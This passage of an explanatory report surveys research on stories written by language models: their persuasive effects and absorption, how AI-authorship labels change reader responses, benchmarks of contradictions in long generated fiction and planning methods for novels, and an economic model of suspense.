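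A fair test would randomly offer some people a story with a message and others a similar story without one, and let everyone ignore the story if they wished. Researchers would then measure the beliefs of everyone who received the offer, including those who never opened the story or gave up after a page. The result would reflect both how many people the story reached and how much it persuaded them, whereas paying people to finish the story would measure only its effect on people who had a reason to keep reading regardless of interest.

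## How readers respond to stories written by models

Findings about human-written stories such as "Murder at the Mall" may not apply to stories written by language models. A model might write a less absorbing story, and readers might respond less to a good story if they know a machine wrote it. Researchers test the first possibility by giving some readers a human's story and others a model's. They test the second by giving all readers the same text and varying whether it is labeled as written by a human or a model.

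### ChatGPT's versions of human stories

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, compared ChatGPT's stories with ones that social scientists had already used in research and public campaigns. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, wrote its own versions from descriptions and materials in the published studies. More than 2,000 people took part in three experiments, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation. Some read a story correctly labelled as written by a person or by AI, and others read one with the labels swapped. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that they could not pick out flattering results afterwards.

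Readers counterargued less when reading ChatGPT's stories than when reading human-written ones in the first and third experiments, and about the same amount in the second. They were less absorbed in ChatGPT's stories in one experiment and about equally absorbed in both kinds in the other two. ChatGPT's stories were often about as persuasive as the human-written ones.

Only one of the paper's experiments found a clear difference in how well human and computer-written stories transported readers, but popular accounts made the result sound simpler. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reported that the computer-written stories were worse at transporting readers. The researchers' own article, which Stuff (2024) republished, also described the human stories as generally more transporting.

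Readers raised fewer objections to ChatGPT's stories in two of the experiments, even though its stories were not more absorbing in any of them. Something other than absorption must have reduced the objections, which does not fit well with the idea that readers object less because they are absorbed.

The reason may have been clarity. In the press release, Chu described AI as good at writing "something that is consistent, logical and coherent" but weaker than people at writing engaging stories. A consistent story should contain fewer of the "false notes" that Green and Brock's students circled. ChatGPT's version of the ferry story might, for instance, include a reason why nobody sent a helicopter. Alternatively, readers may not bother to argue with a story that doesn't interest them.

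A less absorbing story could persuade as well as a more absorbing one if it also provoked less counterarguing. Suppose, using invented figures, that ChatGPT's version lowers transportation (absorption in the story) by 0.3 SD, and that each SD of transportation raises agreement by 0.2 SD. The story then loses 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 SD of agreement. If it also lowers counterarguing by 0.3 SD, and each SD of counterarguing reduces agreement by 0.2 SD, it gains the 0.06 SD back. This is why a measure of absorption alone cannot predict how persuasive a story will be.

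Absorption may also matter less than the theory holds. Direct evidence that absorption (or "transportation") causes persuasion is sparse, according to *Empowering Stories*, a study of how strong protagonists affect readers' sense of control over their lives. In some earlier experiments, changing how absorbed people were did not change how much the story persuaded them.

Fluent prose can make people more likely to agree with a model even when it tells no story. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make predictions such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also read its explanation. The paper calls these explanations narratives, but they had no plot. People who read them followed the model's predictions more often, whether right or wrong, and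 their own decisions became no more accurate.

Chu and Liu's design also helped ChatGPT because people had already decided what each story should be about and which belief it should support. The experiments therefore tested how well the model could write a story more than how well it could invent one.

### Two hundred short stories

Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, used 200 stories to reduce the risk that one unusually good story would distort the result. They asked 100 German students to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, each on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. The students had 50 minutes in a laboratory with no internet connection. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, received the same 100 tasks. Another 380 people each read and rated one story, and the researchers did not mention AI until the end.

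| Average rating (1 to 7) | Students' stories | ChatGPT's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |

Here "appreciation" means finding a story meaningful or thought-provoking. Only the difference in transportation was statistically significant, at 0.21 SD. Its confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.41, so the true difference could be close to zero or about twice as large as the estimate.

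Readers could not reliably tell which stories ChatGPT had written, although people who used chatbots a lot did better. Readers who suspected that a story was by AI were less absorbed in it, whether or not ChatGPT had written it. The suspicion may have made the story less absorbing, or they may have suspected AI because the story was dull.

The human authors were psychology and media students rather than professional writers, and GPT-3.5 was out of date by the time the paper appeared. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how a current model would compare with a good novelist. It also did not measure whether any of the stories changed readers' beliefs.

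In other comparisons, AI-written stories did as well as human ones or better on some measures. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students, though the results for appreciation were less consistent. Rachel Son and colleagues surveyed 260 American adults in 2023 and found that people understood, focused on and emotionally engaged with a machine-generated script as much as a human one, according to the Institute for Public Relations. Genre may explain some of the disagreement, since a model can learn the familiar pattern of a romance from thousands of examples but has less of a pattern to follow in an entertaining story about a saleswoman.

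### Why the students' stories were more absorbing

To explain the gap in transportation, Appel and colleagues used software to count several kinds of words in each story. ChatGPT used more words for positive emotions than the students did (5.5% of all words against 3.6%) and fewer words for time, space and movement. Its stories were also shorter, averaging 318 words against 406. None of these differences accounted for the gap.

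Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in ChatGPT's. The difference was greatest for first-person words such as "I" and "my", which made up 2.8% of the words in the students' stories and 0.2% in ChatGPT's.

The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. With each story weighted by its number of readers, ChatGPT's stories had 2.55 percentage points fewer pronouns. Each additional percentage point of pronouns was associated with a transportation score 0.07 points higher on the seven-point scale.

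*Gap explained by pronouns = −2.55 × 0.07 ≈ −0.18*

*Gap left over = −0.25 − (−0.18) = −0.07*

Pronouns therefore account for about 70% of the difference, and the remainder is too small to distinguish from zero. The 70% figure is uncertain because the total difference was barely statistically significant.

The analysis cannot establish that pronouns themselves absorb readers, because nobody tested the effect of adding pronouns to a story and changing nothing else. Pronouns are common in dialogue, in first-person narration and in passages that reveal a character's thoughts, so any of these may explain the link. Green and Appel cite health studies in which first-person stories were no more transporting than third-person ones, which suggests that changing "Ines" to "I" throughout the ferry story would not be enough to make it more absorbing.

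If the style of narration was the problem, it may be easy to fix. A user can ask a model for a first-person narrator and plenty of dialogue, which is much simpler than teaching it to write better plots.

### Stories that people write with a model

A model can also write a story about the reader. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their circumstances and then begins a story about their own life under a possible future. In one experiment, the story was about the participant needing a medical specialist but facing a 14-month wait because the US government had cut grants for training specialists. The participant continued the story for about six minutes, and the system suggested the next few words whenever they paused. In another experiment, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the participant's day.

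The researchers compared the system with two alternatives. Some people read an expert-written story on the same issue. The science funding story was about a girl whose cancer disappeared after a new kind of immunotherapy. Others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The two experiments had 1,007 and 894 participants.

| Effect of co-writing a personal story (SD) | Compared with an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
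|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt: science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How close the issue felt: satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy: science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Support for the policy: satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 SD would be 13.5 points on the ferry scale, which is large for any kind of story. But the expert-written stories were a weak comparison. Judging by the difference between the two columns, they changed support by about −0.06 SD for science funding and 0.13 SD for satellites, compared with unrelated writing.

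The difference between the two issues may come from what people already knew. Among participants unfamiliar with science funding, the personal story increased support by 0.32 SD more than the expert's story did. Among the rest, it made almost no difference. The researchers also measured support differently in the two experiments, so the results are not strictly comparable.

Absorption seems to have played only a small part. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated that the personal story increased support by 0.15 SD through making the issue feel closer, and by another 0.05 SD because people who felt closer were also more absorbed. Absorption added nothing apart from that. These estimates are correlational, since the researchers could not assign people to feel close to an issue, but they suggest that a model might persuade by making a story personally relevant even if it cannot make the story more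 gripping.

This looks inconsistent with the 2025 experiments, in which personal details made models less than half a point more persuasive. But the models in those experiments used the details to adapt an argument, whereas participants here imagined the policy's consequences in their own lives. The system supplied concrete details, and the participants supplied the first-person perspective and the emotions, partly because the researchers had prevented the system from attributing thoughts or feelings to them.

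People may also be more easily persuaded by a story they helped create. Adding a group that only read a personalised story would show how much of the effect came from the model.

### How an AI label affects a story

*Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) tested author labels before ChatGPT existed. People wrote all the stories, but the researchers told some readers that an AI had. In the first experiment, 325 Germans read about a couple either saying a final goodbye or oversleeping before a flight. Transportation averaged 4.91 among readers who believed the author was human and 4.35 among those who believed it was an AI. This difference of 0.45 SD was about twice the gap between the students' stories and ChatGPT's.

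The second experiment, with 489 Americans, again found a label effect of 0.45 SD for stories about everyday life. For science fiction, the effect was only 0.17 SD and could have been due to chance. Readers with a favourable attitude towards AI were more absorbed overall, but the label's effect on them was not significantly smaller than on other readers.

The AI label came with a short explanation of how creative AI works, including that it generates stories from the structures of existing ones. The other label gave little more than the author's name, year of birth and university. The explanation may have lowered readers' expectations more than the words "written by AI" alone would have.

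Chu and Liu found similar effects with GPT-4. Labeling a story as AI-written reduced transportation (how absorbed readers were in the story), increased counterarguing and weakened the beliefs that the story supported, even when a person had written it. This is the most relevant evidence on how labels affect persuasion, because most other experiments with stories measured only how people experienced or rated the text.

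A label could cancel out an improvement in writing that made a model's stories almost half an SD more absorbing. If each SD of transportation again raises agreement by 0.2 SD, a label that reduced transportation by 0.45 SD would lower agreement by 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 SD, or about 2.3 points on the ferry scale.

Labels also affect how much people like a text. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, using creative writing by ChatGPT. Disclosing that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers tried several ways to reduce this drop, but none did so reliably. They changed the story's perspective, presented the text as a collaboration between a person and AI, had participants read about machines' impressive mental or emotional abilities,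 and gave the software a name and a gender, as PsyPost reports.

*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found that people favoured texts labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points. The 556 participants judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4. They assessed the same features of a text in opposite ways depending on who they thought had written it.

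Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. They gave each of 254 people one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author given. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty. The gap between the two labels was about 4%, not far from the 6.2% in the much larger set of experiments, and chance could easily explain why the two percentages differ.

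Readers estimated that the story had taken about 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human-written and about 6 when it was labeled as AI-written. People who guessed longer times enjoyed the story more, even when they believed AI had written it. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label, while those who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance.

Some readers in a real audience may also overlook or forget a label saying who wrote a story. In the experiment, about 14% of the original 300 participants could not correctly recall what they had read about the author, even though it appeared directly above a very short story. Todasco and Cesare excluded these participants from their main analysis.

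### Why a label might matter less for an argument

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labelling arguments as AI-written changes how persuasive they are. They had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some of the 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100 after people read the messages. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger), and almost the same as with no author given.

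Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief does not explain the result. However, the interval is consistent with a loss of almost a third of the effect, and among older participants the AI label reduced persuasion by about 3 points compared with the human label. Still, an AI label made people less absorbed in stories and less inclined to accept the beliefs the stories supported, but did little to weaken a policy argument.

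Researchers measured different things, which may explain part of the contrast. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human-written. In another, disclosing that AI wrote some advice made its source seem less competent but did not change people's intention to use the advice. People may give lower ratings to a machine's work and still accept what it tells them. But this cannot explain Chu and Liu's results, because their label changed beliefs as well as ratings.

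A few studies did find that arguments were less persuasive when people knew they came from AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, cites research by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect. The review also describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a model. Their belief in the theories weakened more if they thought they were talking to a person.

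Any difference between how readers respond to stories and to arguments probably arises because they rely on the author in different ways. They can accept or check the fact that the island has no doctor regardless of who wrote it, but a convincing description of Ines's fear in the fog depends more on the author's understanding of fear. Messingschlager and Appel cite research in which people credited AI with some ability to plan and act but little ability to feel, and they argue that readers therefore expect an AI's account of human life to be unconvincing. Their science fiction results fit this explanation, since no author has lived in the distant future and an AI might seem well qualified to write about robots.

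Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that logical, fact-based messages are credible whatever their source, and they expect a larger penalty for messages labeled as AI-written if models start to make more personal, human-sounding appeals. They did not test this prediction, and their label described the AI as an expert, which may have reduced any penalty. A model's lack of personal experience also does not fully explain how readers respond to its fiction, since readers do not seem to mind when human novelists write about things they have not done, such as committing murder.

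Another explanation is perceived effort, since readers may value a story partly for the work behind it but care only whether an argument is right. The authenticity explanation that Raj and colleagues favour is similar, because readers who want to hear from another person lose something when they learn that a model wrote the story. All three explanations predict a larger penalty for stories than for arguments, so the existing experiments cannot easily separate them.

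To compare the penalties properly, researchers need to vary the author and the type of message in the same experiment. *AI vs. Human Voices* (Dai, Lee and Kim, 2023) came close, but it varied the voice rather than the author. Its 228 participants heard a human or an AI voice correct myths about COVID-19 vaccines, with or without a story. The human voice was more credible and influenced attitudes more, and its persuasive advantage was larger when it told a story.

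This supports the idea that an artificial source harms stories more than arguments. The difference in credibility did not account for the human voice's advantage with stories, so the result does not support the simplest explanation, that people distrust a machine's story. The voices may also have sounded different. A flat delivery could spoil a story but do little harm to a list of facts, and AI voices have improved since 2023.

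An AI label could also reduce a story's influence by discouraging people from reading it. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested this with 654 participants, who could give up money or working time to finish a story they had started. People rated the story lower when it had an AI label, but they gave up as much money and time, and spent as long reading, as they did without the label. Afterwards, almost 40% said they would have paid less for the same story if AI had written it. Readers' complaints about AI fiction may therefore not predict whether they will stop reading it.

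## Why long stories by models lose consistency

Several of those experiments used stories only a few hundred words long, which left little room for the contradictions that can break a reader's absorption, much less than a novel or a serial has.

### Writing one token at a time

A model writing a story chooses each token (a word or part of a word) based on the request and everything it has written so far. Suppose the first chapter mentions that Ines's father never learned to swim. That fact shapes chapter thirty only if the model gives it enough weight among tens of thousands of other words. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, notes that a passage's position, recency and similarity in meaning can all influence what a model draws on. A recent scene of children diving off the pier could therefore outweigh the one sentence about the father.

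A model can also start a story without having settled the ending. If chapter twenty reveals that the mechanic sabotaged the ferry, a model writing in a single pass can't go back and add a clue to chapter three, as a novelist could, so the sabotage may seem to come from nowhere.

Models can plan over short distances even though they write one token at a time. Elkins describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers looked inside a model as it wrote rhyming couplets. The model identified candidate rhyme words before it began a line, then wrote the line to lead up to one of them. When the researchers suppressed or replaced the planned word, the model built the line around a new one. But this plan covered only a line or two of verse, and a plot has to stay consistent for hundreds of pages.

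Longer stories are also harder to keep consistent because each new passage has more earlier facts to agree with, as Wan and Chen (2026) point out in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. Suppose each chapter adds 20 facts. The tenth chapter must agree with 180 earlier facts, and the fortieth with 780. In total, a ten-chapter story has 900 chances for a chapter to contradict an earlier fact. A forty-chapter story has 15,600, about 17 times as many, though it is only four times as long.

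### How *Lost in Stories* tests for contradictions

Li and colleagues built their benchmark, or standard test, from stories in seven public collections. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, turn each story into a request for a new one of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then removed near-duplicates and trivial cases. Of the remaining 2,000 requests, 751 supplied only a minimal plot, 432 an opening to continue, and 422 an outline to expand. The other 395 supplied a beginning and an end, and the model had to fill in the middle. One request was for a story about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who meets a bull moose on a late delivery.

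The benchmark's five classes of contradiction divide into 19 subtypes. This invented story contains one error from each class:

> Ines left the mainland on Monday evening with nine passengers, among them old Tomas, who had never learned to read. No boat can enter the island's harbour at low tide, because of the rocks. The crossing took two hours. On the way, Tomas read the newspaper aloud to the others. Ines arrived at low tide and steered straight into the harbour, where all eleven passengers thanked her. I tied up the boat and went to bed, worn out by the five-hour crossing.

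| Class | Subtypes | Error in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causes, abandoned plot elements | The two-hour crossing becomes a five-hour one |
| Character | Memory, knowledge, changes in skill, forgotten abilities | Tomas cannot read, then reads aloud |
| The story's world | Basic rules, social norms, geography | A boat enters the harbour at low tide |
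| Factual detail | Appearance, names, quantities | Nine passengers become eleven |
| Style | Point of view, tone, style of writing | "Ines" becomes "I" |

An automated checker, also running on o4-mini, searches each story once for each class of error and pulls out passages that might conflict. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, the class of error and why they conflict.

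To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures), though they probably read quickly, since they were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. But if people paid to look for contradictions miss most of them, ordinary readers may miss them too, and unnoticed contradictions should do little harm to a story's persuasiveness.

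Some of the checker's reports are doubtful. In one example, it flagged a contradiction because a narrator began hitchhiking a decade before the millennium and later says it has been about six years, but the two statements agree if the scene takes place in 1996. The checker also cannot distinguish a mistake from a deliberate contradiction, such as one that sets up a surprise ending.

### How often models contradict themselves, and where

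| Model | Average length (words) | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.300 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

(The last column averages the rates of individual stories, so it differs slightly from errors divided by length.)

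GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of reported errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. GPT-4o wrote about 1,200 words when asked for at least 8,000. GPT-5 averaged one reported error in every eleven stories. The checker misses many errors, but even if the true rate were twice the reported rate, most of GPT-5's stories would contain no contradiction.

The most common errors were in factual detail and in timeline and plot. Most models made more errors when they had only a minimal plot to start from. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words when starting from a minimal plot and 0.39 when continuing an opening.

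Longer stories contained more errors, but roughly in proportion to their length, so a long story had about as many per page as a short one. The correlation between length and errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The error rate in long stories is lower than the number of possible conflicts would suggest, perhaps because most facts never come up again. *ConWriter* (2026), which describes another system for keeping stories consistent, reports that some models made fewer errors per word at 12,000 words than at 3,000.

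Li and colleagues also found that, for six of the seven error subtypes they examined, the original fact appeared on average about a fifth to a quarter of the way through the story, and the contradiction between 34% and 49% of the way through. Geographical contradictions had the widest average gap, at 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words out of 9,000. Confusions of point of view had a gap of only 5%, so they probably have a cause other than the model losing track of an earlier fact.

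These contradictions come earlier than they would if they were equally likely at any point after the original fact. In that case, if a fact appeared 22% of the way through a story, the average contradiction would fall at 61%. Either models are more likely to contradict a fact fairly soon after stating it, or the checker misses more errors near the end.

A model's uncertainty may be a warning sign of errors. Li and colleagues measured how widely two Qwen models spread their probabilities over possible next tokens. This spread, called entropy, was 12% higher in passages with errors than in the whole text for one model and 19% higher for the other. They suggest that a system could stop and check the story whenever entropy rises. But names, dates and numbers may be hard to predict even when they are right, and the researchers did not compare the passages with errors to correct passages of the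 same kind.

### Whether fiction is a special case

Elkins, a literary scholar, argues that good fiction requires more than avoiding contradictions. AI developers have taken legal risks to train models on modern books, including novels, yet the models still struggle to write good long fiction. Elkins calls this the AI-fiction paradox and offers three explanations.

Events in a good plot should surprise readers when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. Readers of *Pride and Prejudice* can't see at first how Elizabeth could come to love Darcy, but later they recognise that Austen had shown his decency all along. Later events in fiction also change the importance of earlier details, as when a murder turns a casual dinner guest into a suspect. And the emotion in a novel's words, sentences and scenes has to fit the emotional course of the whole story.

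The evidence Elkins cites for the first two explanations comes mostly from reading tests. In one, models judged claims about novels and were right 59.8% of the time when a single sentence was enough to check the claim, but only 41.6% when checking it required reasoning about the whole book. In another, seven leading models answered questions about plot, setting and elapsed time, and none performed steadily on texts longer than 64,000 tokens. Elkins acknowledges that neither test measures surprise or inevitability.

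These results may explain why models write poor novels, but that is conjecture. Elkins hypothesizes that single-pass writing, unreliable recall and the lack of revision together make it hard for models to give early details a new meaning. It is also a hypothesis that safety training discourages conflict in stories. The paradox itself rests partly on a guess, because court records show that Meta's staff valued books as training data but don't show that fiction was the reason.

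Elkins also reports, as a preliminary finding, that the same model writes very different novels depending on the prompts and the working method. So part of the problem may come from how people use models, which most of the proposed remedies try to change. Elkins has mixed feelings about solving the problem, because a model that could write moving novels could also use them to manipulate readers.

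### Outlines

The most direct way to settle an ending in advance is to have the model write an outline. Two early systems, Re3 (2022) and DOC (2023), produced an outline, expanded it in stages and then wrote the story from it. DOC used more detailed outlines and added a controller to keep the text close to them.

*STORYTELLER* (2025) tested this with a stronger model, GPT-4o, which wrote stories from 200 prompts, both by itself and as part of several planning systems. GPT-4o then compared the stories, with its own unaided ones set at 50.

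| System | Average length (words) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1,076 | 50.0 |
| DOC, second version | 7,323 | 49.7 |
| STORYTELLER | 7,594 | 72.8 |
| STORYTELLER without its knowledge graph | 7,459 | 67.8 |

The outline made stories seven times as long with no loss of coherence, which is an improvement if longer stories are harder to keep coherent. But an outline leaves out details the model invents as it writes, so if the model gives Tomas a limp in chapter two, the outline for chapter nine won't include it.

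### Graphs as memory

A knowledge graph can record such details. It is a set of people, places and things joined by labelled relationships, such as "Tomas – owns – red boat". *Guiding Generative Storytelling with Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical cycle. The system builds a graph from the user's description of the story. Before each scene, it retrieves the relevant entries and gives them to the model. Afterwards, it adds what changed and deletes entries that no longer apply. In a study with 15 participants, the graph improved action-oriented and clearly structured stories. The study used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which probably needs more help than a large one.

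STORYTELLER uses its graph to check the plot before writing any prose. It reduces each event to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "Ines mends engine", and sets the first and last events of a chapter. It then proposes the next event, looks up what last happened to the people and things involved, and accepts or changes the proposal. It repeats this until the events lead to the chapter's ending. Removing the graph lowered the coherence score by 5 points, so most of the 23-point gain over GPT-4o came from other parts of the system. LongWriter, a much smaller model trained to write long texts, scored 68.3 in the same comparison without this planning.

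Newer models may gain even less from graphs. Wan and Chen tested DOME, a system that combines a changing outline with a knowledge graph, on stories of 10,000 words. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME's stories had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words, against 9.3 when the model wrote the story in one pass. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 11.4 and 8.0. DOME called the model about 3,500 times per story, and the high cost limited it to 20 prompts, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that a complicated memory can make a story worse.

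### Several agents and revision

Some systems divide the work between several copies of a model. *Long Story Generation via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory* (Shi, Huang and Feng, 2025) describes one in which separate agents write the outline, add obstacles to the plot, draft the text and respond as a reader would. The drafting agent then revises the text using the reader agent's comments. A long-term memory stores the main points of the story, and a short-term memory holds the last two outlines.

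Human judges found the new system's stories logical 71% of the time, compared with 37% for DOC's. They found no drift from the original theme in 89% of cases for the new system and 62% for DOC. But Shi and colleagues ran DOC on GPT-3.5 without its detailed controller, while their own system also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a better model may explain much of the difference. The gap in logic between the new system and Ex3, which fine-tunes the model on fiction, was less than two percentage points.

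Wan and Chen found no consistent gain from StoryWriter, another multi-agent system. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it made more errors than single-pass writing (11.8 against 9.3). With GPT-5.6 Luna, it made slightly fewer (7.7 against 8.0).

Revision ought to help, since it lets the writer go back and add the missing clue to chapter three. Most systems combine it with planning or memory, so there is little evidence on how much it helps by itself. Wan and Chen gave their models a tool for correcting earlier chapters, but the models hardly used it. Even in stories of 100,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used it 2.3 times on average and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.1 times. The tool could fix only factual and continuity errors, so these results don't show what a thorough rewrite would achieve.

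### Novels of 100,000 words

Until recently, many models could not reach the length of a novel. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed well at moderate lengths but struggled to meet much longer targets. The simplest solution is to ask for one chapter at a time. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) produced 8,000 stories this way, but still had to exclude some models that repeated themselves, broke off or switched language.

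Wan and Chen combined this approach with a structured record of the story. The model first writes an outline that it cannot change. Before each chapter, it receives the outline and the record, but none of the earlier text. The record lists the current condition of each character, past events that are not in the outline, and anything the story has set up but not yet resolved, such as an unexplained clue. The model can look up earlier chapters if it needs exact wording. It then writes the chapter, rewrites it if the length is wrong, and updates the record.

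Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler method in which the model rewrote a summary of the story after every chapter. A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, counted contradictions by checking only the last 10,000 words or so of each story against everything before them. They limited the check this way because a model asked to judge a whole novel misses too much. In an earlier trial, stories five times as long had only two and a half times as many reported errors.

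| Story length (words) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

*(Contradictions per 10,000 words)*

A novel of 100,000 words written with the record had about as many contradictions per page as a story of 20,000. Compared with the summary, the record reduced contradictions at the longest length by 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna. At 10,000 words, Luna did equally well with either, so a capable model writing a short story needs only a simple summary.

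The record and the ability to look things up both helped. Removing the record raised the rate from 8.4 to 9.4 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 20,000-word stories, even though the model then consulted earlier chapters much more often. Removing the tools for reading, searching and correcting earlier chapters raised it to 9.8.

These rates are tens of times higher than those in *Lost in Stories* because the errors were counted differently, not because newer models are less consistent. Wan and Chen used a different judge with different instructions, and they counted every contradiction, while Li and colleagues counted each subtype at most once per story. The absolute number of errors is therefore very uncertain, and comparisons within one study are more reliable. If the rate of 7.2 per 10,000 words is right, a 100,000-word novel would contain about 70 contradictions. No human readers took part, so we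 don't know how many of these a reader would notice or mind.

Length and cost have become smaller obstacles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced a 100,000-word story for about $1.32, and neither model in the experiment is among the strongest available in late 2026.

Even a model trained to write whole books still has difficulty keeping to a plan. Liu and colleagues found in their survey that researchers have relied almost entirely on prompts to generate stories and have no established way of training models to write them. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) tried a training method. They summarised about 6,000 out-of-copyright books into plans, then trained a model to expand a short request into a plan and the plan into the original book. The model's first chapters did better than GPT-5.5's on all seven writing tests and better than Claude Opus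 4.8's on four. But its adherence to each chapter's plan fell from 73% in the first chapter to 51% in the last one they evaluated, which they consider too low for reliable book-length writing.

How much inconsistency matters to a persuader depends on the length of the story. A leading model's stories of a few thousand words already contain so few contradictions that removing them would probably make the stories only slightly more persuasive. A serial that readers follow for months needs an outline and a reliable record of earlier chapters to stay consistent, though a consistent serial could still be dull.

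## Why stories by models have weak arcs and little tension

A story can be free of contradictions and still be dull, because readers can tell early how it will end. People disagree about which stories are dull, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how a story changes its readers' expectations.

### Suspense as a quantity

Three economists, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, worked out how an author should release information to keep an audience entertained. They describe the audience by the probability it gives to each possible ending. A moment is suspenseful if those probabilities may be about to change a lot, and surprising if they have just done so:

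*Suspense = expected value of the sum, over all endings, of (next belief − current belief)²*

*Surprise = sum, over all endings, of (current belief − previous belief)²*

Suppose the ferry story can end happily or unhappily. Halfway through the crossing, a reader puts the chance of a happy ending at 0.5, and the next scene will move it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. Belief in each of the two endings will shift by 0.4, so suspense is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. If the reader already puts the chance at 0.8 and the scene will move it only to 0.85 or 0.75, suspense is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

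A small chance of disaster can restore much of the suspense. Suppose the reader's estimate is 0.8, and there is a one-in-eight chance that the engine is beyond repair, which would lower the estimate to 0.1. If the engine starts, the estimate rises to 0.9. Suspense beforehand is 2 × (⅞ × 0.1² + ⅛ × 0.7²) = 0.14, whichever outcome follows. Surprise is only 0.02 if the engine starts, but 0.98 if it doesn't.

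Ely and colleagues also proved that the suspense in a story is limited. If readers judge the odds correctly and the story eventually reveals its ending, the suspense of all the scenes adds up, on average, to a total fixed by what readers believed at the start. For two equally likely endings, the total is 0.5. In the first example, the engine scene uses 0.32, which leaves 0.18 for the rest of the crossing.

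More clues cannot raise the total tension, but the author can choose how to spread it across the chapters. Spreading it evenly is best if, as the economists assume, people prefer several fairly tense chapters to one very tense chapter and others with no tension. A spoiler uses it all up at once, as the opening line "This is how Ines saved her father" would do before the boat had left the harbour.

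Spreading suspense evenly produces a familiar kind of plot, in which twists become rarer and larger as the story goes on. In a ten-chapter mystery where the hero is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, the formulas give a 15% chance of a twist in the second chapter and under 3% in the last. An early twist might move the reader from 66% sure of the hero's guilt to 28%, while one in the final chapter would move them from 97% to zero.

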